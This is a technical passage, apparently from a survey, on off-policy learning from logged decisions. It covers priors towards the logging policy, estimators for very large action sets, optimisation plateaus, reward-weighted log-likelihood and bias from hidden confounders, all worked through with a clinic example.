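The logging policy existed before the log, so μ₀ can be set to its parameters. This suggests replacing the common training penalty ‖μ‖², which pulls the learned parameters towards zero, with ‖μ − μ₀‖², which pulls them towards those of the logging policy.

The experiments used images from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The logging policies had learned from 1,000 correctly labelled images. A correct label earns a reward of 1, and the table gives the average reward on new images over ten simulated logs. The last method replaces the policy's probabilities with their logarithms so that its objective has no misleading local optima.

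| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| IPS, pulled towards zero | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| IPS, pulled towards the logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Log-probabilities, pulled towards the logging policy | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the differences among the last three methods are not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, only the methods that stayed near the logging policy improved on it. These methods had an advantage because μ₀ contains what the logging policy had learned from correct labels. But when London and Sandler estimated μ₀ from the logged actions alone, the rewards on CIFAR-100 were still 0.546 and 0.614, so the log contains most of this information.

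Sakhi and colleagues combine a prior with a version of logarithmic smoothing that is linear in the policy's probabilities. Their learner maximises the smoothed estimate minus KL(Q‖P)/(λn). Averaged over 200 simulated logs, the bound guaranteed that the learned policy would close 26.3% of the gap between the logging policy's reward and a perfect policy's. The learned policies closed 36.8% of it, about the same as with implicit exploration. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) gives a PAC-Bayesian analysis of exponential smoothing, which raises each propensity to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it.

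### What a poor logging policy costs

Staying near the logging policy is a good idea only if that policy was reasonable. As London and Sandler made their logging policy more random, the advantage of staying near it gradually disappeared. When the logging policy was worse than choosing at random, their method did worse than pulling the parameters towards zero. They consider this case unlikely because nobody would have a reason to deploy such a policy.

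That argument is more convincing for software than for human habits. Suppose the clinic's doctors were hesitant and treated only 10% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Then 56.5% of patients would recover, against 62.5% if the doctors tossed a coin. A prior that copies this habit independently for severe and mild cases gives "treat nobody" a probability of 0.81 and "treat everyone" only 0.01.

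With 1,000 rows and λ = 1/√n, the learner of Sakhi and colleagues would then find a policy with a value of about 0.60, compared with 0.66 under a prior that gives all four rules the same probability. With 10,000 rows, the values are 0.69 and 0.70, because the divergence stays the same size while the log grows. A poor prior therefore lowers the policy's value most when the log is small and the prior has the most influence. An analyst can check for this problem by comparing the average logged reward with the IPS estimate for random choice.

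### Updating the policy repeatedly

Many organisations deploy the learned policy, collect a new log under it and train again. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the PAC-Bayesian bound to this situation. The bound holds simultaneously for all updates and uses all the data collected so far. It still contains the divergence from the original prior.

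If every policy in the class gives the best action at least some fixed probability, regret shrinks like one over the square root of the total number of logged rows. An adjusted estimator can make regret fall faster with the number of updates if the best action is clearly better than the others in a large enough share of contexts.

Haddouche and Sakhi started their tests from a uniformly random policy and kept the total number of decisions fixed. The best possible average reward was 0.8. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adjusted method's average reward was 0.678 after one update and 0.791 after ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.207 after one update, 0.455 after ten and 0.558 after a hundred. Each new policy chose good actions more often, so the next log contained more information about them. An organisation that has only an old log cannot get these gains.

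Both of their methods also beat or nearly matched a sequential version of CRM on every dataset. The comparison somewhat favours them, since the CRM version learned only from the latest batch of data.

### A network that fits every row

The table shows the complexity measures for the class of all assignments of two actions to n rows with distinct contexts.

| Method | Measure of complexity | Size for this class |
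|---|---|---|
| CRM | Logarithm of the covering number | At least 2n log 2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Natarajan dimension | At least n |
| Wang and colleagues | Logarithm of the number of policies | At least n log 2 |
| London and Sandler; Sakhi and colleagues | Divergence from the prior | Depends on the learned policy |

The first three measures grow as fast as the number of logged decisions, so the guarantees never become informative. A tighter bound would not help without further assumptions. Jin and colleagues show that, for classes whose dimension d is at most 1.5cn, every learner has expected regret of at least 0.12√(d/(cn)) in the worst case. This lower bound does not shrink when d grows in proportion to n.

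The objectives themselves also fail in the earlier worked example with coin-toss logging, where the best policy was worth 0.70 and copying the log was worth 0.50. The penalty of Wang and colleagues equals 2 for every policy there, so it does not affect the choice of policy, and the learner copies every action that earned a reward. Logarithmic smoothing without a prior also leads to copying, because each row's contribution still rises with its weight. The penalty of Jin and colleagues, at the strength their theorem requires, stops the learner from matching more than half of the rows. The learner then matches the half with the highest rewards, and this policy is again worth 0.50.

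The divergence from a prior behaves differently because it depends on the policy the learner chooses. A prior fixed before n coin tosses can't predict them, so a policy that reproduces them all has an average divergence of at least n log 2, or 0.69 per row. With 1,000 rows and λ = 1/√n, the penalty KL(Q‖P)/(λn) is about 22, while the estimate can't exceed 2, so a learner that maximises this bound will not copy the log.

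A PAC-Bayesian bound can thus be informative for a large network, as Flynn and colleagues found, but only if the network barely uses its ability to fit individual rows. This condition is hard to meet. If a network has a million parameters and training on the log reduces the variance of each by 1%, the second term of London and Sandler's formula is about 5,000. In the example with 100,000 rows, the guarantee was negative when the total exceeded 215. Keeping σ² equal to σ₀² removes the second term, but London and Sandler point out that the first term grows in proportion to n if both variances shrink like 1/n to keep the policy precise.

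The experiments don't settle how well these objectives work with deep networks. London and Sandler, Wang and colleagues, Sakhi and colleagues, and Haddouche and Sakhi all trained linear models, and Jin and colleagues searched over decision trees with at most five levels.

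## Very large action sets and the difficulty of optimisation

The clinic has two possible actions, but a film or shopping site may have to choose among millions of items, which makes the importance weights much larger. If the logging policy draws uniformly from 10,000 items, a policy that always picks one item has a mean squared weight of 10,000, so a million rows have an effective sample size of only 100. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) found that the mean squared error of IPS rose more than 300-fold when the number of actions went from 10 to 5,000 with the log size fixed. The policy class also grows, and the logarithm of its size is about 20 times as large with a free choice among a million actions in each context as with a free choice between two.

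Most research on this problem has looked for better estimators, which exploit similarities between actions. Aouali and Sakhi argue that the main obstacle is that, with so many actions, the usual objectives are too hard to maximise, however accurate they are.

### Weighting clusters of actions

Saito and Joachims's estimator, *marginalised IPS* (MIPS), pools similar actions. In its simplest form, each action belongs to a cluster c, such as a film's genre. Write π(c | x) for the total probability that a policy gives to the actions in a cluster. MIPS replaces the weight of each action with the weight of its cluster:

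V̂_MIPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( π(cᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(cᵢ | xᵢ) ) rᵢ

MIPS needs overlap only at the level of clusters, so a policy may recommend a film that is missing from the log if the log contains others of the same genre. Its variance is never higher than that of IPS. However, MIPS also assumes that an action affects the reward only through its cluster. When this is false, the bias grows with the differences in reward within clusters and with the distance between the candidate and logging policies.

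Suppose a site has four films and one kind of viewer. The last two columns are for the next estimator.

| Film | Genre | Share of log | True reward | Model's prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comedy | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | Comedy | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | Thriller | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | Thriller | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With unlimited data, MIPS selects the cluster with the highest average reward under the logging policy. The average is 0.45 for thrillers and 0.42 for comedies, so it selects thrillers, with C and D tied. IPS would select A, the best film, but MIPS misses it because the site mostly showed viewers the other comedy.

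Smaller clusters reduce this bias but bring the weights closer to those of IPS. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) describes this as a dilemma between bias and variance, and adds a reward model to avoid it.

### A reward model within clusters

Their estimator, OffCEM, is a doubly robust estimator that uses cluster weights:

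V̂_OffCEM(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) Q̂(a, xᵢ) + ( π(cᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(cᵢ | xᵢ) ) ( rᵢ − Q̂(aᵢ, xᵢ) ) ]

With unlimited data, it selects the action with the highest corrected prediction. The correction is the model's average error in that action's cluster, again weighted by how often the logging policy chose each action. In the example, the model's predictions are 0.3 too low for comedies and 0.2 too high for thrillers. Acting greedily on the model alone would select C, but A has the highest prediction after the correction.

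This works because the model correctly predicts the differences between films of the same genre, a condition called *local correctness*. Logged data can then be used to correct the overall level of each genre. If the model had predicted 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, the corrected predictions would be 0.34 and 0.44, and OffCEM would select C. More data would not help, because the correction shifts the predictions for all films in a genre by the same amount.

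### Learning only the choice of cluster

*POTEC* (Saito, Yao and Joachims, 2024) turns the same idea into a two-stage learning algorithm. Within each cluster, the policy always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The learner then uses the log to train only the choice of cluster. For a site with a million items in 2,000 clusters, the learner compares 2,000 options instead of a million.

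With unlimited data, POTEC selects the same policy as OffCEM. All actions in a cluster get the same correction, so the action with the highest predicted reward before the correction also has the highest after it. POTEC therefore only needs to compare the top action from each cluster. The number of clusters determines how much POTEC relies on the reward model. It is the direct method when there is only one cluster, and ordinary doubly robust learning when each action has its own.

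In simulations with 4,000 rows, 2,000 actions and 30 clusters, POTEC clearly beat IPS, doubly robust learning and the direct method, even though Saito and colleagues tuned only those three on the true policy value. POTEC still did best when they assigned 30% of the actions to the wrong cluster, but it lost its advantage over IPS and doubly robust learning when about half were wrong. It also did best on two document-labelling datasets with thousands of labels, using between 2 and 100 clusters. One of its two clustering methods on those datasets used the complete labels, which a real log would not contain, but the other used only logged data and did almost as well.

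### Plateaus

Aouali and Sakhi's argument starts from how a learner maximises these estimates. It usually adjusts a softmax policy by following the gradient, and the gradient for an action's score is

π(a) × ( r(a) − average reward under π )

In a single context with a separate score for each action, an action with a tiny probability has a tiny gradient, however good it is. If the policy starts out uniform over a million actions, every action has a tiny probability.

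Suppose one action earns 1 and all K − 1 others earn 0. The policy's value is then p, the probability of the right action. Aouali and Sakhi prove that if the step size is at most 1, a step can raise p by at most 4.5p², which implies

1/pₜ − 1/pₜ₊₁ ≤ 4.5

At the start, 1/p equals K, and it has to fall to 10 before the policy's expected reward reaches 0.1. This takes at least (K − 10)/4.5 steps, or about 13,000 steps for 60,000 actions and 222,000 for a million. With a step size of 1, the true number is close to K. The result applies to IPS, MIPS, OffCEM and any other objective that is linear in the policy's probabilities. For POTEC, K is the number of clusters, which helps to explain why it trains more easily.

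Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with exact gradients and one score per action, the learner always approaches the best policy. If it starts from a uniform policy over K actions, its regret after t steps is at most 5K²/t. Other starts can be worse. For example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that starts with more probability on the second action than on the first may spend a long time choosing mostly the second.

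A different update rule might also shorten the plateaus. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) multiply each term of the gradient by a gate that depends on how good and how unlikely the action is. They prove that, in a limiting version of the method, the time to leave a poor policy grows only logarithmically with how unlikely the best action was relative to the poor action. Aouali and Sakhi's bound doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam either. Adam rescales small gradients, and they used it in some of their tests.

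### Local maxima

When actions share parameters, the learner can also get stuck permanently. Suppose three actions have a single feature, with values −1, 0 and 1, and earn rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1 respectively. The policy has one parameter θ and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θ × feature). A learner that starts at θ = 0 moves towards the action that earns 1. A learner that starts at θ = −2 moves towards the action that earns 0.6, because to reach the better action it would first have to put more probability on the action that earns nothing.

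Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, prove that the number of local maxima can be exponential in the worst case, even if the log contains the reward of every action. Aouali and Sakhi extend this result to estimates from ordinary logs, where the exponent grows with the number of actions. It is unclear how often real problems resemble the worst case. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that a learner with shared features can still reach the best policy, depending on how the features represent the actions.

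### A reward-weighted log-likelihood

Aouali and Sakhi propose giving up on estimating the policy value and maximising

Û(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(rᵢ, pᵢ) log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the propensity and g is a weight that is never negative. Without g, this would train the policy to imitate the log. The weight makes it imitate successful decisions more strongly. Their main version, cLPI, uses g = r / max(p, τ), so it differs from IPS with clipped propensities only in replacing π with log π.

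This objective is concave for the softmax policies defined earlier, in which scores are linear in θ, so every local maximum is also a global maximum.

1. The logarithm of a softmax probability is log π_θ(a | x) = θ · φ(x, a) − log Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_b exp(θ · φ(x, b)). The first term is linear in θ.
2. Differentiating log Z(x) once gives the average of φ(x, A) when A comes from the policy. Differentiating again gives the covariance matrix of φ(x, A). In any direction v, the second derivative is therefore the variance of v · φ(x, A), which cannot be negative. So log Z(x) is convex, and log π_θ is concave.
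3. A sum of concave functions with non-negative weights is concave. If the learner also subtracts (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ > 0, the second derivative is at most −λ in every direction, so there is exactly one maximum.

In the example with three actions, weighting by the true rewards gives a single maximum at θ ≈ 0.38, where the action that earns 1 is the most likely. The logarithm also removes the plateau, because the gradient no longer contains the factor π(a). When only one of a million actions earns 1, a learner with a step size of 1 reaches p = 0.1 after 12 steps instead of about a million.

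Earlier work had used the same idea, including London and Sandler's log-probability objective. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) adopted a similar objective because training on the original one could stall early. Chen and colleagues give classifiers as a familiar example, since almost everyone trains them on log-likelihood even though the real goal is expected accuracy, which is just as easy to differentiate.

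### Tests with up to a million actions

Aouali and Sakhi tested 11 methods on three recommendation datasets.

| Dataset | Actions | Rows in the log |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 60,000 | 132,744 |
| Twitch (live streams) | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| GoodReads (books) | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

The experiments used half of each person's history as the context and hid the other half. The reward was 1 if the recommended item was among the hidden items and 0 otherwise. The logging policy drew recommendations from the 100 items that best matched the person's history.

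The log-likelihood methods beat the value estimators on all three datasets. They also gave similar results across batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, whereas small changes to these settings could make the value estimators collapse. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood methods' results was about a tenth as large as for the value estimators. POTEC came closest to the log-likelihood methods: it could match cLPI on MovieLens with 1,000 clusters, but not on Twitch with any number of clusters that Aouali and Sakhi tried. Value estimators with pessimistic penalties still did worse, whatever the strength of the penalty.

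Estimators with lower error did not produce better policies. Exponential smoothing consistently had a larger mean squared error than MIPS but produced better policies. The log-likelihood objectives produced the best policies, although their errors were too large to fit on the same chart.

In the cleanest comparison, Aouali and Sakhi took another version of their objective, with g = exp(r/β), and changed only log π to π. The results were worse at every β they tried. The advantage was smaller with fewer actions. On a reduced MovieLens with up to 500 films, clipped IPS learned faster than cLPI, although cLPI produced the better policy after ten passes through the data.

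The tests have two limitations. First, for each context, the log contained at most 100 different items, so it had no information about nearly all of the actions. When Aouali and Sakhi restricted the policy to those items, IPS became stable and improved greatly, and cLPI also improved. Second, the comparison left out the direct method. Aouali has separately developed a reward model that shares information between actions, and its advantage over ordinary reward models grows with the number of actions.

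### What the log-likelihood cannot do

Û does not estimate the policy value, so an organisation cannot use it to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one, or to choose among trained policies. Those decisions still require one of the estimators that Û replaces in training.

The objective also favours the logging policy, by an amount that depends on g. The table shows what each version would learn in the clinic from unlimited data, assuming the clinic then always takes the learned policy's most likely action.

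| Weight g | Learned probabilities are proportional to | Policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | π₀(a given x) × Q(a, x) | Treat severe only | 0.65 |
| r / max(p, τ), with τ ≤ 0.1 | Q(a, x) | Treat everyone | 0.70 |
| exp(r/β), any β | π₀(a given x) × average of exp(r/β) | Treat severe only | 0.65 |

Under the first and third versions, mild patients go untreated because the doctors rarely treated them. When outcomes are random and either 0 or 1, a small β does not pursue reward greedily, although Aouali and Sakhi describe it that way. As β shrinks, the third version approaches the first.

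Taking the most likely action is essential. If the clinic instead drew treatments at random according to the probabilities that cLPI learns, 63.9% of patients would recover, slightly fewer than the 64.5% under the doctors' decisions.

The proof of concavity covers only softmax policies with linear scores. It still applies if an organisation freezes a trained network and adjusts only the last layer, but not if it trains the whole network. Aouali and Sakhi expect log-likelihood to remain easier to train even then, because its gradients resemble those of ordinary classifiers. Their large tests used fixed representations of the contexts, so they covered only the linear case.

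### Better optimisation and overfitting

Earlier sections attributed poor policies to overfitting, because in an interpolating class the policy that maximises the objective copies the log. Aouali and Sakhi instead attribute them to the learner's failure to reach the maximum. A learner stuck on a plateau needs a better optimiser, but in an interpolating class a better optimiser reaches the overfitted policy sooner. Slow training can even help in such a class, for the same reason that stopping early can.

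Replacing π with log π doesn't stop the policy from copying logged actions. If every context is distinct, an interpolating policy maximises Û by giving a probability of 1 to every logged action that earned a reward, just as it would with IPS. In the earlier coin-toss example, where the best policy is worth 0.70, such a policy is worth at most 0.60 on the logged contexts. Subtracting a different baseline in each group of contexts solved the problem in that example, but here it would make some of the weights negative. A term with a negative weight grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, and the objective is no longer concave. Setting negative weights to zero would keep it concave, but the learner would then ignore every logged decision that turned out worse than the baseline.

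The three large benchmarks were unlikely to reveal this problem. No item earns more than 1, so repeating a recommendation that earned 1 is never a mistake. Aouali and Sakhi came closest to testing for the problem when they replaced up to 30% of the rewards with 0.5, so that some bad recommendations also earned a reward. Log-likelihood still beat IPS, but the version with exponential weights, which favours a reward of 1 over 0.5 more strongly, began to overtake cLPI.

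Some of their other evidence is consistent with either difficult optimisation or overfitting. They attribute POTEC's lead over OffCEM entirely to easier optimisation, because the two methods would select the same policy with unlimited data. With a finite log, however, POTEC also searches a far smaller policy class, so it has less opportunity to overfit. Reduced overfitting could also explain their finding that policies with fewer parameters often did better. On GoodReads, the default policy had to learn at least a million parameters, one or more per book, from only 400,000 rows.

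An analyst can use the training data to distinguish overfitting from poor optimisation. If a learner overfits, its estimate on the training rows rises above the value any policy could achieve, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues observed with IPS. If it fails to optimise, some other method will find a policy that scores higher on the learner's own objective. Chen and colleagues found this on handwritten digits with complete labels, where networks trained on log-likelihood had better expected accuracy on the training images than networks trained directly on expected accuracy. An analyst can run the same check on a log by computing the IPS training objective for the policy that cLPI learned. If the result is higher than the value that IPS training reached, IPS training failed to maximise its own objective.

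## What hidden confounders do to a learned policy

Better optimisation, smaller policy classes and longer logs all help a learner find the policy with the highest estimated value, but they are useful only if the estimates approach the true values as the log grows. When the log omits a common cause of action and outcome, the estimates approach the wrong values, and the learner may choose a bad policy with high statistical confidence.

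As earlier sections showed, without its severity column the clinic estimates a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, and IPS estimates the value of treating everyone at 0.54 and of treating nobody at 0.75 (the true values are 0.70 and 0.55). With 100 patients, the estimates are noisy enough that "treat everyone" scores higher in about one log in eleven. With 1,000 patients, this almost never happens. More data therefore makes the clinic more likely to withhold a treatment that works. Under that policy, 55% of its patients would recover, compared with 64.5% under the doctors' own decisions.

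### The gap between nominal and true propensities

Write u for the hidden variable and suppose that x and u together contain every common cause of action and reward. The true propensity is π₀(a | x, u). The nominal propensity e(a | x) is its average over the people in context x, and it is all that an analyst can estimate without u. Let q(a, x, u) be the average reward of action a for people with a given x and u, and let m(a, x) be its average over everyone in context x. A learner needs m(a, x), but the log supplies Q(a, x), the average recorded reward of the people who got action a. The two are related as follows, with averages taken over U among people in context x:

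(1) Q(a, x) = E[ (π₀(a | x, U) / e(a | x)) × q(a, x, U) ]

(2) = m(a, x) + Cov( π₀(a | x, U), q(a, x, U) ) / e(a | x)

The ratio in line 1 measures how over-represented each kind of person is among those who got the action. For treated severe cases in the clinic, it is 1.8, as calculated earlier. Line 2 holds because the ratio averages 1, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes the same gap as a difference between two populations, since the logged average is taken over the people who got the action, whereas a new policy will be applied to everyone.

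The last term in line 2 is the confounding bias b(a, x). For treatment, the covariance is −0.08, and dividing it by 0.5 gives a bias of −0.16. For no treatment, the bias is 0.10/0.5 = 0.20. These biases account exactly for the errors in the estimates of 0.54 and 0.75. The bias is zero if the doctors ignored the hidden variable or if it doesn't affect the reward. The bias doesn't depend on the number of rows, so collecting more data won't reduce it.

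Other estimators have the same bias. A reward model fitted to the log learns Q(a, x), which includes b(a, x). The correction in a doubly robust estimator averages Q(a, x) − Q̂(a, x) under the nominal propensities, so the estimator also estimates Q(a, x), whatever the reward model. If the log contains the true propensities, however, IPS remains unbiased even without the severity column, as explained in the section on reward models.

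### From bias to regret

The bias of a policy's estimated value is the average of b(a, x) over the actions the policy would choose:

B(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) b(a, X) ]

With unlimited data, the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest V(π) + B(π). This sum is at least as high for π̂ as for the best policy in the class, π_Π, so

V(π̂) + B(π̂) ≥ V(π_Π) + B(π_Π)

Rearranging gives

regret(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) − B(π_Π) ≤ 2 max over π in Π of |B(π)|

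In the clinic, the difference in bias is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, and the regret is 0.15. The factor of 2 is necessary because if the best policy's estimate is too low by some amount and a bad policy's is too high by the same amount, the learner can choose the bad policy even when it is worse by nearly twice that amount. A bias shared by every policy does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

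A finite log adds chance errors to the bias from hidden confounders. *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) bounds regret when the bias comes from misspecified models instead, but the argument has the same structure. The bound adds the largest bias in the policy class, a term proportional to √(d/n), and the errors from fitting the models and searching for the best policy. Here d is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of logged decisions. A longer log shrinks √(d/n) but does not reduce the largest bias.

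### How a richer class finds the flattering errors

The largest bias depends on the policy class. Suppose the clinic has two wards of equal size with the same mix of patients, and the log records the ward but not the severity. Doctors in ward A treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, as before. Doctors in ward B do the opposite, perhaps because they reserve the treatment for patients they expect to do well. In ward B, 86% of treated patients and 35% of untreated ones recover. The table shows what IPS would estimate with unlimited data.

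| Policy | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Treat nobody | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Treat in ward A only | 0.625 | 0.445 |
| Treat in ward B only | 0.625 | 0.805 |

If the clinic must choose one action for everyone, the biases in the two wards cancel and it correctly treats all patients. If the rule may depend on the ward, the clinic treats patients only in ward B, with a regret of 0.075. The larger class lets the learner pick, in each ward, the action that looks better because of the error, and the largest bias rises from 0 to 0.18.

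The cancellation is exact only because I chose symmetrical numbers, but the same effect occurs to some extent whenever the bias varies between contexts. A policy that must act similarly in many contexts averages their biases. An unrestricted policy picks the action with the highest m(a, x) + b(a, x) in each context, and goes wrong wherever the difference in bias outweighs the true difference in reward. Contexts with small treatment effects are therefore the most vulnerable. A richer class can still be worth having if effects vary a lot and the biases are small.

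*Should They Shoot?* (Verronneau, Ortiz-Angel and Perchet, 2026) simulated a footballer's choice between shooting and keeping the ball, with a hidden variable that made shots both more likely and more successful. In states where players rarely shot, the few recorded shots came from unusually good opportunities. Shooting was beneficial in only 5% of these states, but a standard neural network got the direction of the effect wrong in 87% of them. In one set of simulations, the network recommended shooting in 99% of all states.

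Their remedy pulls the learned effect towards the players' habits, so the policy shoots less in situations where players usually don't shoot. This reduced the recommended shooting rate to about 30% and the regret from 0.46 to 0.13 percentage points. The remedy works to the extent that players already tend to choose well and the recorded context shows when they do. In the clinic data without a severity column, the doctors appear to treat exactly half of their patients, so their habits would not correct the learned effect in either direction.

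Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar error in the video game Pong. A strong player hits the ball to the centre mainly when the opponent is stuck in a corner. When the opponent is masked from the recordings, centre shots look better than they are. Two standard deep learners trained on these recordings, one of them with a memory of earlier frames, failed to play well. A third learner that practised in the masked game also failed, so the restricted view explains part of the difficulty. Learning from the recordings made performance worse still.

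### Why the log cannot reveal the problem

A variance penalty can't detect confounding bias, because it measures how much an estimate would change from one log to another and the bias is the same in every log. With 1,000 patients and no severity column, the standard errors are 0.028 for "treat everyone" and 0.031 for "treat nobody". CRM would need a penalty strength λ of about 83 to reverse the ranking of these two policies, compared with the roughly 11 that its bound implied for the clinic's four policies. With 10,000 patients, it would need about 260. Checking the average importance weight doesn't reveal the confounding either, because the average is 1 for both policies.

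Held-out rows have the same defect as the training rows. If the clinic sets aside a fifth of its log, "treat nobody" will score about 0.75 there too, which looks like a successful replication. Verronneau and colleagues compared networks on 22,507 real decisions from professional football. The network that best predicted held-out outcomes recommended shooting 81.8% of the time, while the players shot 31.4% of the time. This shows that a network can predict recorded outcomes well and still recommend an implausible policy, although it doesn't prove that the policy was wrong, because nobody knows the true effects in the real matches.

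Better diagnostics would not help, because a clinic with identical patients, coin-toss assignment and a harmful treatment could produce the same log, as the first section explained. Any learning method must therefore withhold treatment with the same probability p in both clinics. Its expected regret is 0.15p in the original clinic and 0.21(1 − p) in the other, where treatment lowers the recovery rate from 0.75 to 0.54. The larger of these is at least 0.0875 for any p, so no method can guarantee a lower expected regret from this log, however many patients it contains.

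The clinic therefore needs information from outside the log. If it can't get any, it can only work out worst-case bounds under an assumed limit on the confounding.

### Instruments

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) defines an *instrument* as a variable that influences the action, is independent of the hidden confounders and has no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the clinic's software shows doctors a treatment reminder on randomly chosen days. On those days, they treat all severe cases instead of 90%, and 30% of mild ones instead of 10%. The treatment rate rises from 0.50 to 0.65 and the recovery rate from 0.645 to 0.665. Since the reminder affects recovery only through treatment, the benefit per additional patient treated is 0.02/0.15 = 0.13, and the clinic learns that treatment helps.

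This figure is the average benefit for patients whose treatment the reminder changed, assuming it never led a doctor to withhold treatment. The average for all patients is 0.15. To set a policy for everyone, the clinic has to assume that other patients respond similarly. It also needs about 9,000 patients for the rise of 0.02 to be twice its standard error.

Liao and colleagues tested instruments in a simulation that combined logs from two different populations. With instruments, the error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 rows per log to 0.085 with 16,000. Without them, the error of the same procedure levelled off near 0.30, and that of a regression on the pooled logs levelled off near 0.31. The instruments gave very noisy estimates when there were few rows, so they outperformed the other methods only on larger logs. The simulation was also built so that the instruments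 were valid, which can't be guaranteed with real logs.

A valid instrument may also carry too little information. If the action is a dose, a yes-or-no instrument provides only two equations, and many dose-response curves satisfy both. Lin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments*, ask which small adjustment to current doses is still safe. In their example, the true curve is 3 cos x − cos 2x, and the instrument identifies only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 2. A common choice is the possible curve with the smallest average square, cos x + cos 2x, but adjusting doses along its slope worsens outcomes at an initial rate of 1/2 per unit of adjustment. They instead take the curve with the smallest average squared slope, 1.6 cos x + 0.4 cos 2x. Adjusting doses along its slope improves outcomes at an initial rate of 8/5.

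The guarantee has a short proof. Let h be the curve with the smallest average squared slope and g the true one. Any mixture of the two also satisfies the equations, so moving from h towards g can't reduce the average squared slope. This implies E[h′(g′ − h′)] ≥ 0, and therefore

E[ g′h′ ] ≥ E[ (h′)² ] ≥ 0

The left side is the initial rate of improvement, averaged over patients, so some patients may still do worse. The method also assumes that the hidden confounder shifts everyone's outcome without changing the effect of the dose. That would be false in the clinic, where treatment helps severe cases twice as much as mild ones.

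### Proxies for the hidden variable

Sometimes the log contains proxies for the hidden confounder, which are variables related to it. *Proximal causal inference* uses two, which *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) describes as one on the treatment side and one on the outcome side. Suppose 70% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones arrive with a referral letter, and 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones have a fever. Among patients of equal severity, letters and fevers are unrelated to each other and to the doctors' decisions, and a letter has no effect on recovery. The log would show the following:

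| Patients | Recovered | Had a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, with letter | 51.8% | 77.3% |
| Treated, no letter | 58.2% | 67.6% |
| Untreated, with letter | 69.7% | 32.4% |
| Untreated, no letter | 77.7% | 22.7% |

Within the treated group, the recovery rate and the fever rate both depend only on the share of severe cases, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Recovery falls by two thirds of a point for each extra point of fever. Half of all patients have a fever, so the clinic extends the line from the treated group's fever rate of 77.3% to 50% and gets a recovery rate of 51.8 + (2/3) × 27.3 = 70%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 55%. Both rates are correct, and the clinic can calculate them without observing anyone's severity. With more complicated variables, the line becomes a *bridge function*, which the analyst estimates by solving an equation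 that links the two proxies.

The method needs each proxy to be connected to the rest of the data only in the permitted ways. The proxies must also satisfy *completeness*, meaning they contain enough information to distinguish the possible values of the hidden variable. If letters were equally common among severe and mild patients, the fever rates would not differ within a treatment group and there would be no line to extend. A yes-or-no fever record would also be too coarse for a confounder with three levels.

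Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection*, gradually removed information from both proxies and added noise in a simulated dosing problem. The average regret of one established method rose from 4.29 to 5.87. A version that focused on accuracy near the apparently best dose had lower regret, but it still rose from 3.30 to 4.89. In their main tests, learners that ignored the special role of the proxies did consistently worse than the proximal ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a proximal estimator, using earlier clinical observations as one proxy and current ones as the other, ranked policies correctly in 82–100% of test cases where naive estimators failed.

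### A small randomised sample

Randomising treatment for some patients breaks the link between severity and treatment. In the clinic, a trial with about 110 patients, half of them treated, would identify the better of the two policies 95% of the time, whereas a confounded log of a million patients would point to the worse one almost every time. The trial patients must resemble those the policy will be used for, and a rule that can differ between wards would need about 110 patients in each ward.

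If the clinic simply pools 110 trial patients with 1,000 logged ones, the expected recovery rates are 0.56 with treatment and 0.73 without, so the clinic would still withhold treatment despite the trial. Bareinboim and colleagues treat combining logged and experimental data as a separate learning problem, in which a system first learns what it safely can from confounded logs and then refines its policy through experiments.

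### Measuring the confounder

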